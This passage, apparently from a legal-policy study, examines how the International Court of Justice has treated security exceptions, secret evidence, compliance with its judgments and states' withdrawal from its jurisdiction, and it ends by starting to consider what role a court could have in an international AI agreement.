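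The United States asked the Court to dismiss part of the case at the outset under two exceptions, one for essential security and one for the arms trade. In 2019 the judges held that both were defences on the merits. The final American submissions, printed in the ICJ's *Certains actifs iraniens* (2023), included a defence under these exceptions and an objection that the Court lacked jurisdiction over the claims about Bank Markazi.

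The Court rejected the essential security defence and found that the United States had breached several of the treaty's protections, as Ebrahimi (2026) discusses in *Between Procedure and Substance*. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Rejects Iran's Bid to Release Assets Frozen by US*, the Court ordered the United States to compensate Iranian individuals and companies but could not rule on the claim about the central bank. The objection to jurisdiction over that claim succeeded because the treaty's protections did not extend to central banks, not because of the security exception.

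Iran's third case concerns sanctions that the United States lifted under the 2015 nuclear agreement and reimposed in May 2018, when it left that agreement. Iran sued in July. On 3 October the Court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports of medicine, food and aircraft safety parts to Iran. It said the treaty's exceptions might cover some of the sanctions but could not plausibly cover restrictions on these goods. That same day, the United States gave notice that it would end the treaty, but this did not affect the cases already before the Court.

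The United States then asked the judges to rule before the merits on two exceptions, one for measures "relating to fissionable materials" and the other for essential security. It argued that both applied to the whole case, that deciding them early would be fair and efficient, and that the Court should give it "wide discretion" and "substantial deference" on national security. In the ICJ's *1955 Treaty of Amity* (2021), the judges replied that they would have to examine whether essential security interests existed and perhaps whether the sanctions were reasonable and necessary, questions that belonged to the merits.

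The judges unanimously rejected the use of the essential security exception before the merits stage. They included Charles Brower, whom the United States had appointed for the case, although he voted to allow the nuclear exception at that point. The case still appears to be at the merits stage more than eight years after Iran filed it, so the Court has yet to decide whether either exception justifies the sanctions.

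The Court has rejected the United States' defence under the "necessary" wording in all three cases decided so far, while France succeeded with a self-judging clause. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and two of the American defences involved military force, which the Court judges strictly. But in 2023 the Court also rejected the defence for financial measures.

### Choosing between an exception and a reservation

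An essential security exception usually affects who wins a case, whereas a reservation to jurisdiction can stop the Court from hearing the claim. Djibouti's case against France illustrates the difference. France had consented only to the claims in Djibouti's original application, so the Court refused to consider later French arrest warrants for two Djiboutian officials. France still had to defend its refusal to hand over the file, which the application covered.

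A state that relies on an exception may therefore spend years in court, face interim orders and have to explain its security concerns in public. The best counterargument is that a government with a sound reason can still win outright, and that its treaty partners will trust its promises more if judges can check its excuses for breaking them. Parties that want more protection can specify in the treaty how the court must rule. The 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru provides that if a party invokes the security exception in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies".

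A reservation avoids most of this exposure but leaves the treaty obligation intact, so other parties can still protest or retaliate if the state breaks it. But they cannot get a judgment, and because of reciprocity the reserving state may be unable to get one against them.

A fully self-judging exception creates a different problem, because it can make the obligation meaningless. If Arcadia can lawfully close its ports whenever it says security requires it, Ruritania gains little from the promise to keep them open. Defenders can answer that Arcadia must still act in good faith, and that a duty to give reasons makes a false excuse harder to maintain. Negotiators can also let a state judge what is necessary but have a court decide whether the conditions for using the exception exist. A World Trade Organization panel took a similar approach in 2019, when it decided for itself that an emergency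 existed between Russia and Ukraine but largely left Russia to judge which trade restrictions were necessary.

These solutions suit commercial treaties better than arms treaties. A trade agreement still covers a lot when security measures are exempt, but nearly every obligation in an arms treaty affects security, so a broad exception could excuse almost any violation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state also judges this for itself, but it has to leave the treaty openly and explain why, so it cannot claim the benefits of membership while excusing itself from the rules.

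## Secret evidence and the Court's ability to find facts

A government that invokes a security exception may have to show that the threat was real, but its best evidence may be secret, like the intelligence that the United States withheld in Nicaragua's case against it. The problem would probably be worse under an arms treaty, because a state that cheats usually tries to hide the violation.

### What the Court can ask for

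Articles 48 to 51 of the Statute let the Court decide how evidence is taken, ask the parties for documents, commission an inquiry or an expert report, and question witnesses. Under the ICJ's Rules, the judges can also call their own witnesses, request information from international organisations and gather evidence on site, as they did in 1997 when they toured a disputed dam project on the Danube.

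The Court cannot force a state to produce evidence. If a government refuses to hand over a document, Article 49 of the Court's Statute provides only that "formal note" be taken of the refusal. The judges may draw an inference from it, but the Statute sets no rule for when they should.

The Court has no established procedure for using evidence that one party is not allowed to see. Suppose Arcadia sues Ruritania for hiding banned missiles, and its best evidence is the transcript of a telephone call between two Ruritanian generals. If Arcadia files the transcript, Ruritania receives a copy and learns that someone tapped the line. A closed hearing would exclude the public but not Ruritania. Arcadia may file only an extract, but it must then deposit the whole document with the Court's registry. If it doesn't file the transcript at all, its lawyers cannot refer to it at the hearing. Other states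 that intervene to argue about the treaty's meaning also receive the pleadings and attached documents.

### Britain's missing naval orders

The Court faced this problem in its first contentious case, *Corfu Channel*. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters between Corfu and the mainland, and 44 sailors died. Britain sued Albania but could not prove who had laid the mines.

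The Court reasoned that a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible, so the victim may rely more freely on inference. It sent naval experts to the coast to test what lookouts could have seen at night. They concluded that Albanian posts keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying. By 11 votes to 5, the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

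Britain also withheld evidence. According to a naval document in its own pleadings, the ships had made the most of their chance to study Albania's defences. The document also referred to orders known as XCU. The Court asked for the orders, but Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. Its representative said the relevant instructions covered only how to respond to fire from the shore.

In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce its naval orders, citing secrecy. The ICJ (1949) accepted that it could not know what the orders contained, but declined to infer from the refusal anything that differed from what the ships had actually done. It held by 14 votes to 2 that their passage on 22 October 1946 was lawful. The judges had other evidence about the passage, including testimony from naval officers, so their approach was defensible. But it gave governments reason to think that pleading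 secrecy carried little risk.

### Proof in Nicaragua's case

When the United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it in 1985, the judges lost the party that knew most about American operations. They had to rely largely on public material and Nicaragua's witnesses. They used press reports to support other evidence but not as the sole proof of a fact, since many articles can repeat a single source.

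In Nicaragua v. United States, the judges gave more weight to officials' statements that acknowledged something unfavourable to their own government, and treated these as a kind of admission. President Reagan, for example, had dismissed the mines in Nicaragua's harbours in an interview as homemade devices that could not sink a ship.

This approach also hurt Nicaragua. One of its witnesses, the former CIA analyst David MacMichael, conceded under questioning by Judge Schwebel that arms had reached Salvadoran guerrillas through Nicaragua until early 1981. The Court accepted this and also considered a State Department booklet on Nicaraguan subversion that the United States had published but never filed. However, it found too little proof that significant shipments continued after early 1981. Schwebel disagreed at length and accused Nicaraguan officials of deceiving the Court.

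American intelligence might have changed that finding, but probably not the result, because the Court held that supplying arms to rebels is not an armed attack.

### Serbia's defence council minutes

Bosnia had to prove what leaders in Belgrade had known and intended during the Bosnian war. The Supreme Defence Council, which directed the Yugoslav army, kept minutes of its meetings. Serbia gave them to the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia for the trial of former president Slobodan Milošević, but persuaded the tribunal to keep parts confidential on national security grounds. The copies available to Bosnia had passages blacked out.

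Bosnia asked the Court to demand the full text, and the Court declined. In its judgment, the ICJ (2007) said that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the tribunal's records. It noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions from the missing passages, but did not say that it had drawn any. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, argued in dissent that the Court should have required unedited copies.

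Lawyers and others involved in Serbia's request for secrecy said Belgrade's real aim was to keep the archives from the ICJ, according to a press report reproduced in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*. Analysts quoted in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* (2007) thought the missing records had seriously affected the outcome. IWPR's *New Light Shed on Belgrade Role in Bosnian War* (2007) reported that extracts in a book by an ally of Milošević revived the criticism that November.

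It is harder to say what the full minutes would have proved. The website Peščanik points out that the judges in the Milošević trial had them in June 2004, when they ruled that they could be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that Milošević had joined a plan to destroy part of the Bosnian Muslims, in Srebrenica and six other places. But that ruling, made halfway through the trial, only decided whether the evidence could support a conviction, and Milošević died before a verdict. The stronger criticism is that the Court did not use its power to ask for the minutes, so nobody knows whether Serbia would have refused.

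### Uganda's own inquiry

The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 for invading and plundering its territory. In its 2005 judgment, the Court said it would be cautious about evidence that came from a single source or had been prepared for the case. It preferred records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and testimony from witnesses whom experienced judges had already cross-examined.

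A Ugandan commission of inquiry under Judge David Porter met the last description. Uganda set it up in 2001, after UN experts accused its officers of looting gold, diamonds and other resources. Both governments accepted the commission's report as credible, and the Court used it to check the UN's findings, so Uganda lost partly on evidence it had gathered itself. A more secretive government would not have held such an inquiry, or would not have published the results.

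The two states could not agree on compensation, and the Congo eventually claimed more than 11 billion dollars. In 2020 the Court appointed four experts to help estimate the losses. Uganda objected that this would relieve the Congo of its duty to prove its claim. In 2022 the Court awarded 325 million dollars, including 60 million for natural resources, which was close to one expert's estimate. The Congo had claimed for 180,000 war deaths, but the Court settled on a range of 10,000 to 15,000 and did not adopt another expert's much higher estimate.

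### Standards of proof

The party that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. How strong the proof must be depends on the charge.

| Case | What the applicant had to prove | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel* (1949) | That Albania knew about the mines | Inferences that leave "no room for reasonable doubt" |
| Bosnia v. Serbia (2007) | That Serbia committed genocide | "Fully conclusive" evidence |
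| Bosnia v. Serbia (2007) | That Serbia failed to prevent or punish genocide | "A high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" |
| Congo v. Uganda (2022) | The amount of damage | An estimate within the range the evidence suggests |

Milanovic, writing on EJIL: Talk!, considers the "fully conclusive" standard practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt, and thinks it would also apply to war crimes. Bills, in a thesis, contrasts the standards for grave allegations with the more flexible ones the Court applies elsewhere. The Court does not always say which standard it is using, as Judge Higgins complained in the Oil Platforms case.

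A high standard of proof protects governments from false accusations, but because the Court cannot compel states to produce documents, it also favours a guilty state that keeps its records closed. The *Corfu Channel* approach to inference can reduce that advantage, but it works best when the facts allow only one explanation, which is rare when the Court must determine what a government intended.

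### UN investigators in the Myanmar case

The Gambia could not send its own investigators into Rakhine State. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, it relied on satellite imagery and on the work of a UN fact-finding mission and the UN investigative mechanism known as the IIMM. The ICJ's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026) has 54 paragraphs on questions of proof, 24 of which deal with outside fact-finders.

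The fact-finding mission had asked only whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that something had happened. Milanovic reports that the Court therefore treated the mission's findings with some caution, but considered its methods rigorous and found it more credible on the whole than similar sources in earlier cases. The IIMM collected evidence to the standard of a criminal trial, and the Court gave its reports considerable weight.

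Myanmar's lawyers called the fact-finding mission biased and its standard of proof too low, van den Berg reported. They also complained that the mission quoted anonymous witnesses, according to Just Security. Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, told the judges that citing a campaign group's report is not enough to prove a fact (Courthouse News). *From fact finding to fact proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) describes Myanmar's wider warning against "outsourcing adjudication to non-judicial bodies".

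The objection to anonymous witnesses is serious because a government can hardly challenge an accuser it cannot identify. The Court and the investigators partly solved this problem. The IIMM gave both parties 40 witness statements, nine analytical reports and notes of interviews with two military defectors. It shared material only if the people who provided it agreed, and blacked out identifying details where necessary. Witnesses also testified in closed sessions, according to Impunity Watch's *Merits Hearings End in ICJ Genocide Case Between The Gambia and Myanmar*.

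This is the closest the Court has come to a working method for sensitive evidence. A neutral body kept the full files and chose what both sides could safely see. But the arrangement was designed to protect witnesses, and it might not protect a spy agency's methods as well, because even a short extract can reveal them.

The six dissenting judges thought the majority had become too flexible about evidence. But according to Milanovic's summary of their opinion, they objected mainly to what the majority inferred from the UN material, not to the material itself.

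The Court also found that Myanmar had breached the 2020 order to preserve evidence. Such an order is useful even if the state disobeys it, because the breach is much easier to prove than what the missing evidence contained.

### Germany's figures on arms for Israel

At the interim stage of a case, the judges may have little besides the parties' own statements. In April 2024 Nicaragua asked the Court to stop German arms exports to Israel. Germany answered that the monthly value of its export licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. It also said that 98 percent of licences since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 were for "other military equipment", which German law treats separately from "war weapons". The four licences for war weapons covered training ammunition, propellant charges for tests and 3,000 portable anti-tank weapons.

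Nicaragua argued that it did not matter whether German supplies went straight into battle or refilled Israel's stocks. The German categories are less informative than they sound, because "other military equipment" can include parts for tanks.

The Court cited Germany's licence figures when it refused the order. Later approvals brought the total since October 2023 to about €485 million by May 2025. The figures Germany gave the judges ended in March 2024, so the later total does not show that it misled them. A licence only permits export. The exporter may deliver months later, or never, so figures for new licences could not show what had reached Israel or how its army had used it.

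The judges could examine delivery records at the merits stage, if the case gets that far, but Talmon does not expect those hearings before the second half of 2029. A government that controls the records therefore has a considerable advantage at the interim stage, although it takes a risk if it gives the Court figures that later prove false.

### Should the Court investigate more itself?

Some of the Court's judges have wanted it to do more to find facts. In the oil platforms case, Hisashi Owada of Japan thought it should have taken a more active part because the two sides had unequal access to evidence. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma of Germany criticised their colleagues for weighing conflicting scientific reports without appointing experts.

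Others think the Court can rely on outside investigators. These investigators can start while witnesses' memories are fresh, and they have staff who know how to interview survivors or read satellite images. The Court's fifteen judges would do this work more slowly and probably worse. The Myanmar case supports this view, at least for mass atrocities, which leave survivors and burned villages. But a hidden weapons programme may leave very little for outsiders to see. UN investigators also exist only if a UN body votes to create them.

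The Court should ask a state for specific documents when an applicant can show that they exist and matter, as Bosnia did. If the state refuses, the judges should explain what they infer from the refusal and why. The Court could do this under its present powers, without its own investigators.

### Letting judges see intelligence

Handling intelligence would require larger changes. A judge or an independent expert could read the original document in private and give both parties a summary. A lawyer with a security clearance could challenge secret evidence on behalf of a party that is not allowed to see it, as happens in some British cases. Since 2015 the rules of the EU's General Court have allowed it to consider security material without showing it to the other side. At the Yugoslav tribunal, a government could supply confidential information solely as a lead to new evidence, and the prosecutor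 could not disclose it without that government's consent.

Adopting such methods at the ICJ would be difficult. Article 43 of its Statute requires each side to receive a copy of every document the other produces, and the judges cannot override the Statute in their Rules. Amending the Statute requires the same approval as amending the UN Charter, including ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. States that wanted a secret procedure would find it easier to create a separate tribunal by treaty.

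Even if the Court could examine secret evidence without showing it to the accused state, states might refuse to submit it. The judges and their staff come from many countries, some of them rivals, and one leak could expose an informant or end a valuable source. Much intelligence also comes from allies, who may not permit its use. The accused state would also have reason to object, because it could not properly answer evidence it had never seen. Intelligence can also be wrong. In February 2003 the United States presented the Security Council with detailed claims about Iraqi weapons, and many of them proved false.

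Governments are more willing to tell inspectors where to look than to give a court secret evidence. In February 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's Board satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the Board demanded access to the sites. Inspectors could then have taken samples and produced evidence that everyone could examine, without revealing more about American surveillance. But North Korea refused to let them in, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

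## Whether states obey judgments, and whether they leave after losing

A state that loses at the Court can obey the judgment or refuse. It can also withdraw the consent that exposed it to the suit, so that no other state can sue it on the same basis again. North Korea did something similar in 1993, when it responded to the IAEA's demand for access by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

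### Article 94 and the veto

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every member promises to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If the loser does not carry out a judgment, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which can recommend or decide on measures "if it deems necessary". Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, notes that only the winning state can invoke the article, that it covers only judgments, and that the Council may choose to do nothing. At the time of that study, the Council had never based an enforcement measure on Article 94.

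Article 94 of the UN Charter has had one full test, which followed Nicaragua's victory over the United States in June 1986. Nicaragua's ambassador invoked the article in *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua* (Astorga, 1986). Five countries then put a draft resolution before the UN Security Council (1986). It called for "full and immediate compliance" and asked the Secretary-General to keep the Council informed, but included no sanctions.

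On 28 October 1986, the United States vetoed a draft Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, according to United Nations records. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Council votes on peaceful settlement, but Article 94 is in a different chapter, so the United States could vote on its own compliance. Six days later, the General Assembly repeated the call in a non-binding resolution, *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986). Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after an election had brought in a government friendlier to Washington.

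A permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to protect its allies as well as itself. Other states are more likely to face enforcement by the Council, but it cannot be relied on to act. In 2002, Honduras complained to the Council that El Salvador was not carrying out a judgment on their border, and the Council took no enforcement action.

### What the compliance studies measured

Most scholars who have studied the Court's judgments report that states usually obey them. Paulson's *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (2004) examined recent cases, and the legal scholar Constanze Schulte covered the Court's whole history in a book the same year. Posner and Yoo took their figures from Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams.

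| Study | Judgments examined | Test of compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte | 27 judgments on the merits from 1946 to 2003 that required a state to act | The state did what the judgment required, whatever its motives | "Generally satisfactory", with no open refusal after Nicaragua's case |
| Paulson | 14 final judgments from 1989 to 2004 | The state accepted the judgment as final and made a reasonable effort in good faith | No open refusal, but weaker compliance in five cases |
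| Llamzon | Those five cases, with later events | The judgment shaped what the loser did, whatever it said | Substantial but imperfect compliance |
| Ginsburg and McAdams | 39 cases with a recorded result from 1947 to 2003 | The state complied or did not, with no middle category | 25 complied, or 64 percent |

Studies reach different conclusions about compliance partly because they define it differently. Paulson assumed compliance when information was scarce and nobody had complained in public, so a state that ignored a judgment could count as compliant if its opponent had given up. Llamzon counts a judgment as successful if it reduced tension and resolved the source of the dispute, even if the loser denounced it. Jones (2014), in *Why Comply*, separates disobedience from practical problems that prevent a willing state from carrying out a judgment.

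Whether the border case between El Salvador and Honduras counts as a success depends on how researchers define compliance. Both governments accepted the 1992 judgment at once, but ten years later they had marked only 120 of the border's 233 miles, and armed clashes had occurred nearly every year. Llamzon still regards the outcome as largely successful because the judgment settled most of the territorial question, though a stricter researcher could reasonably call it a partial failure.

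Llamzon wanted to test the Japanese judge Shigeru Oda's claim that states disobey judgments in cases they never wanted to contest. Oda had counted only two merits judgments between 1976 and 1999 against states that had objected to the Court's jurisdiction. These were the Tehran hostages case and Nicaragua's case, and neither losing state obeyed.

Llamzon concluded that the way a case reaches the Court is a poor predictor of compliance. Of the five cases in which Paulson found weaker compliance, three had come by special agreement, the route with the best compliance record in Posner and Yoo's table. The samples are too small to settle the matter, but they give little support to the idea that consenting to a particular case guarantees compliance.

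### Why the overall rate says little about security

Eight of Paulson's fourteen cases concerned boundaries or islands. Only one, the oil platforms case, was mainly about the use of force, and the court did not order either side to do anything. Some of the territorial disputes involved soldiers, but the sample contains no order to stop a war or give up a weapon.

Suppose states bring 90 boundary disputes to the Court and obey 81 of the judgments, and bring 10 disputes about current fighting and obey 2. The overall compliance rate is 83 percent, which would mislead a government deciding whether to accept the Court's jurisdiction over an arms treaty. States also choose which disputes to submit. Two governments that want a border settled will often accept any of several lines, so a ruling helps them agree on one, as Ginsburg and McAdams argue. A government that thinks it needs a weapon to survive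 has no such interest in agreement.

Four of the six open refusals on Schulte's list concerned mines, nuclear tests, hostages or support for rebels, which fits this explanation. The other two concerned oil and fishing. Some refusals did not last. Albania ignored the *Corfu Channel* judgment for decades but reached a settlement with Britain in 1992. The two governments carried it out in 1996, 47 years after the Court found Albania responsible.

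Selection can also make the Court look less effective than it is. States that expect to obey a judgment may settle before it is issued, leaving the Court with the most stubborn states. The overall compliance rate can therefore overstate or understate the Court's effectiveness, and the individual security cases are more informative.

### Libya and Nigeria give up territory

In 1973 Libya occupied the Aouzou Strip, a desert region of 114,000 square kilometres in northern Chad. The two countries fought over it, and Libya suffered heavy losses in 1986 and 1987. In 1989 they agreed to take the dispute to the Court if they could not settle it themselves within about a year.

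The Court awarded the whole strip to Chad in February 1994. Libya at first rejected the judgment and reportedly sent more troops. After a month of negotiations it accepted the result, and its last forces left on 30 May. A small UN observer group, which the Security Council had sent at both governments' request, monitored the withdrawal.

Libya's compliance was good but incomplete. Paulson found that all seven maps in a Libyan book published in 1999 for the revolution's thirtieth anniversary still placed the strip inside Libya. Llamzon cites evidence that Libya supported Chadian rebels in the region as late as 2003. However, Libya no longer officially claimed the territory, and the two armies did not resume their war.

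Nigeria's withdrawal from the Bakassi peninsula is a harder test of whether states obey judgments than Libya's case, because Libya had already lost on the battlefield and had agreed to the case. In late 1993 Nigerian troops moved into Bakassi, a fishing area on the Gulf of Guinea with possible offshore oil. Cameroon accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in March 1994 and sued later that month. Nigeria contested jurisdiction and lost. In October 2002 the Court held by 13 votes to 3 that Bakassi belonged to Cameroon and that Nigeria had to withdraw.

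Nigeria's government initially objected to the ruling, partly because most of the peninsula's residents were Nigerian. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, then brought the two presidents together, and a joint commission worked on the details. In June 2006 they signed an agreement at Greentree, an estate near New York, with the United States, Britain, France and Germany as witnesses. Nigerian troops left that August, and Nigeria handed over the remaining area in August 2008.

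After the judgment, it still took almost four years and considerable mediation for Nigeria to withdraw its soldiers. But the judgment had settled who owned Bakassi, so Annan only had to negotiate how Nigeria would leave. The case is the best evidence that a state can lose a unilateral suit over territory its army holds and still obey.

Uganda provides some further support. It had already withdrawn its army from the Congo when the Court ruled against it in 2005, but in 2022 it paid the first of five annual instalments of court-ordered compensation.

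These countries had advantages that parties to an arms dispute might lack. The fighting had stopped or could stop without endangering the loser's survival, and outsiders could see whether the troops had left. A government ordered to destroy hidden weapons could claim to have obeyed while keeping some of them.

### Orders during a crisis

Iran's refusal to release the American hostages is the clearest case of a state disobeying the Court. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran's leaders endorsed the seizure. Iran ignored the Court's interim order that December. The next month the Soviet Union vetoed sanctions against Iran in the Security Council. On 24 May 1980 the Court unanimously ordered Iran to release the hostages, but Iran did not comply.

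Iran freed the American hostages on 20 January 1981, after Algeria had negotiated a settlement covering frozen Iranian assets and claims between the two countries. The United States withdrew its claim for compensation as part of the settlement. The war Iraq had started in September 1980 also put pressure on Iran. The Court's judgment strengthened the American legal position, but it is hard to argue that it secured the hostages' release.

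Many orders in security cases are provisional measures. The Statute's wording was unclear, so until 2001 governments could plausibly argue that such orders did not bind them. That year the Court held in *LaGrand* that they are binding. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) puts substantive non-compliance since then at around 50 percent of cases. States have always obeyed orders to report on what they have done, though, which is evidently much easier than changing a military policy.

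In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine. Russia did not, and the Kremlin said it could not take the order into account. Ukraine had little hope of help from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The Court later ruled that it lacked jurisdiction over the invasion, but this does not excuse Russia's disobedience, because the order was binding while it was in force. In an older case brought by Ukraine, the Court found in January 2024 that Russia had breached an interim order from 2017, partly by keeping its ban on the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body.

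Israel's compliance with the 2024 orders is more disputed. Israel appeared in court, filed a report, and said that its operations complied with international law. It read the May order on Rafah as allowing operations that did not threaten to destroy the Palestinians there, and it continued its offensive. The orders on humanitarian aid are less open to interpretation. They required Israel to ensure that aid got in, but it blocked all aid deliveries to Gaza from 2 March to 19 May 2025. The Court has not yet ruled on whether Israel breached the orders.

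Myanmar now faces the same decision after a final judgment. Its government called the genocide ruling a "great disappointment" (*Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026)). It also called the ruling unfair and stressed that the judges had not been unanimous (ABC News' *Myanmar dismisses the UN court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026)), but a divided judgment is as binding as a unanimous one.

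France said it would seek action in the Security Council (The Jerusalem Post, *France seeks UN Security Council meeting over Myanmar rejection of ICJ ruling*). France can raise the matter as a threat to peace, but only The Gambia, as the winning party, can invoke Article 94. China could veto either attempt. On 7 December it was the only country to break with the consensus when the UN Human Rights Council urged Myanmar to comply. UN human rights chief Volker Türk told the meeting that the military had continued its attacks since the judgment (ABC News, *UN Human Rights Council adopts call for Myanmar to comply*, 2026).

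These are bad signs, but it is too early to count the case as open defiance. Myanmar's two-year period for reporting on reparation has barely begun, and a government that denounces a judgment may still carry out part of it, as Libya and Nigeria did.

### Leaving the Court's jurisdiction

Withdrawing from compulsory jurisdiction protects a state from future cases, which disobeying a single judgment does not. The table lists the main withdrawals since 1974, except the American termination of 1985.

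| State | Trigger | What it left | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Interim orders on nuclear tests, 22 June 1973 | Optional clause, 2 January 1974 | Six months |
| Israel | No suit of its own; the United States had announced its exit on 7 October 1985 | Optional clause, 21 November 1985 | Six weeks |
| Colombia | Nicaragua's suit over islands and sea boundaries, 6 December 2001 | Optional clause, 5 December 2001 | One day before the suit |
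| United States | Judgment for Mexico over consular rights, 31 March 2004 | Disputes protocol to the consular relations convention, 7 March 2005 | Eleven months |
| Colombia | Judgment on its boundary with Nicaragua, 19 November 2012 | Pact of Bogotá, 27 November 2012 | Eight days |
| United States | Palestine's suit over the US embassy in Jerusalem, 28 September 2018 | Disputes protocol to the diplomatic relations convention, announced 3 October 2018 | Five days |
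| United States | Interim order for Iran over sanctions, 3 October 2018 | 1955 treaty with Iran, 3 October 2018 | Same day |
| Kenya | Judgment on its sea boundary with Somalia, due on 12 October 2021 | Optional clause, 24 September 2021 | Eighteen days before the judgment |

Only two of these eight exits followed a final judgment against the state that left. Most governments left when they faced a suit or an interim order, or expected to lose. Israel's reasons are the least certain, because the timing suggests but does not prove that it followed the United States.

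Leaving early does not always prevent a case. Colombia terminated its declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 2001, but Nicaragua could still sue because the Court had jurisdiction under the Pact of Bogotá. Colombia said in its notice of termination, which the United Nations publishes, that it would send a new declaration "in due course", but it never did.

In 2012 the Court confirmed Colombia's ownership of the disputed islands but gave Nicaragua a large area of the surrounding sea. Colombia denounced the Pact eight days later, and its president, Juan Manuel Santos, argued that neighbours should settle their borders by treaty. But a denunciation takes effect only after a year, so Nicaragua could still file two more cases, the second on the next-to-last day. The Court accepted jurisdiction over both. In 2022 it found that Colombia had violated Nicaragua's rights in the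 waters awarded in 2012, and in 2023 Colombia won the other case.

France's exit was more effective. When France resumed nuclear testing in 1995, New Zealand had no current French consent to jurisdiction, so it tried to reopen its old case, but the Court refused.

The United States tried to obey the 2004 judgment for Mexico, which covered 51 people, many of them on death row. In February 2005 President George W. Bush instructed state courts to give effect to it, and a week later the United States left the protocol that had made the case possible. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the president could not impose the judgment on the states without legislation. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August, despite a new interim order from the International Court of Justice.

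The United States had relied on both protocols and the 1955 treaty when it sued Iran over the hostages. By the end of 2018 it had given notice to leave all three, so it could not use them again if another government seized its diplomats. This suggests that Washington had come to value protection from being sued more than the ability to sue.

Colombia's actions in 2026 do not belong in the table because they did not change the Court's power to hear cases against it. In October it left the Hague Group, a bloc that coordinates measures against Israel (The Rio Times, *Colombia Confirms Exit From Hague Group*, 2026). It had co-chaired the group (Rizzo, *Colombia*, 2026). It had also withdrawn from its role in South Africa's case against Israel (The Jerusalem Post, *Colombia withdraws from South Africa’s ICJ lawsuit against Israel, court says*).

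### How many losers stayed

Most states that lose remain in the optional clause system. Since 1986, at least thirteen respondents have lost all or part of a merits judgment in cases that invoked optional clause declarations. This count includes boundary disputes in which neither side got everything it wanted. The United Nations still lists ten of the thirteen as participants: Belgium, Costa Rica, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Honduras, Japan, Nicaragua, Nigeria, Norway, Senegal and Uganda. The other three, the United States, Colombia and Kenya, left.

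Some of the states that stayed narrowed the jurisdiction they accept, which can give a government much of the protection of leaving without the publicity. Nigeria replaced its declaration in April 1998, while Cameroon's case against it was pending, with one that excludes territorial disputes and armed hostilities. Japan lost a case about its Antarctic whaling in 2014 and excluded disputes over marine life the following year. Canada, Germany and Britain narrowed their declarations after suits they had not lost.

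Four of the thirteen defeats involved troops or armed groups on another state's territory. Nigeria, Uganda and Nicaragua continued to accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction afterward, while the United States withdrew. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they count against the idea that any government that loses a case over military action will withdraw. They fit better with the view that great powers leave because they have other ways to protect themselves.

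### What this means for the three positions

The claim that vital interests do not belong in court is strongest during a crisis. Iran, Russia and Israel all continued policies that the judges had ordered them to stop. The claim is weaker after the fighting ends, since Libya and Nigeria withdrew their forces from land they had considered important enough to occupy. A court seems more likely to influence the terms on which a conflict ends than to stop it.

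Nigeria's compliance in the Bakassi case also seems to contradict Guzman's view that rulings have little influence when the stakes are high. One could reply that Nigeria's survival was never in question, and that American and European pressure contributed to its compliance. The withdrawals from jurisdiction support the sovereignty costs argument more directly. Colombia and the United States gave up their own chance to use a court so that they could avoid further suits, which they probably would not have done if losing had not harmed them.

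Supporters of compulsory jurisdiction can point out that most losing states keep accepting the Court's jurisdiction and that open refusals of final judgments have been uncommon since 1986. This record is a good reason for a middle power to consider accepting the Court's jurisdiction. It is much less reassuring for parties to an arms treaty who worry mainly about a permanent member of the Security Council, because that state could veto enforcement of the judgment and then withdraw from the treaty's court clause.

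## What role a court could have in an AI agreement

The two countries with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, are permanent members of the Security Council, and neither accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. A treaty to limit dangerous AI development would depend on both. Like the drafters of arms treaties, its drafters would have to decide what role to give a court. But they would be regulating a technology that private companies develop, changes within months and has many civilian uses.

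### What existing texts and proposals provide

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 29, the parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, including their regular conference. The article does not mention a court. Few security disputes would arise under the convention anyway, because it excludes national defence and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

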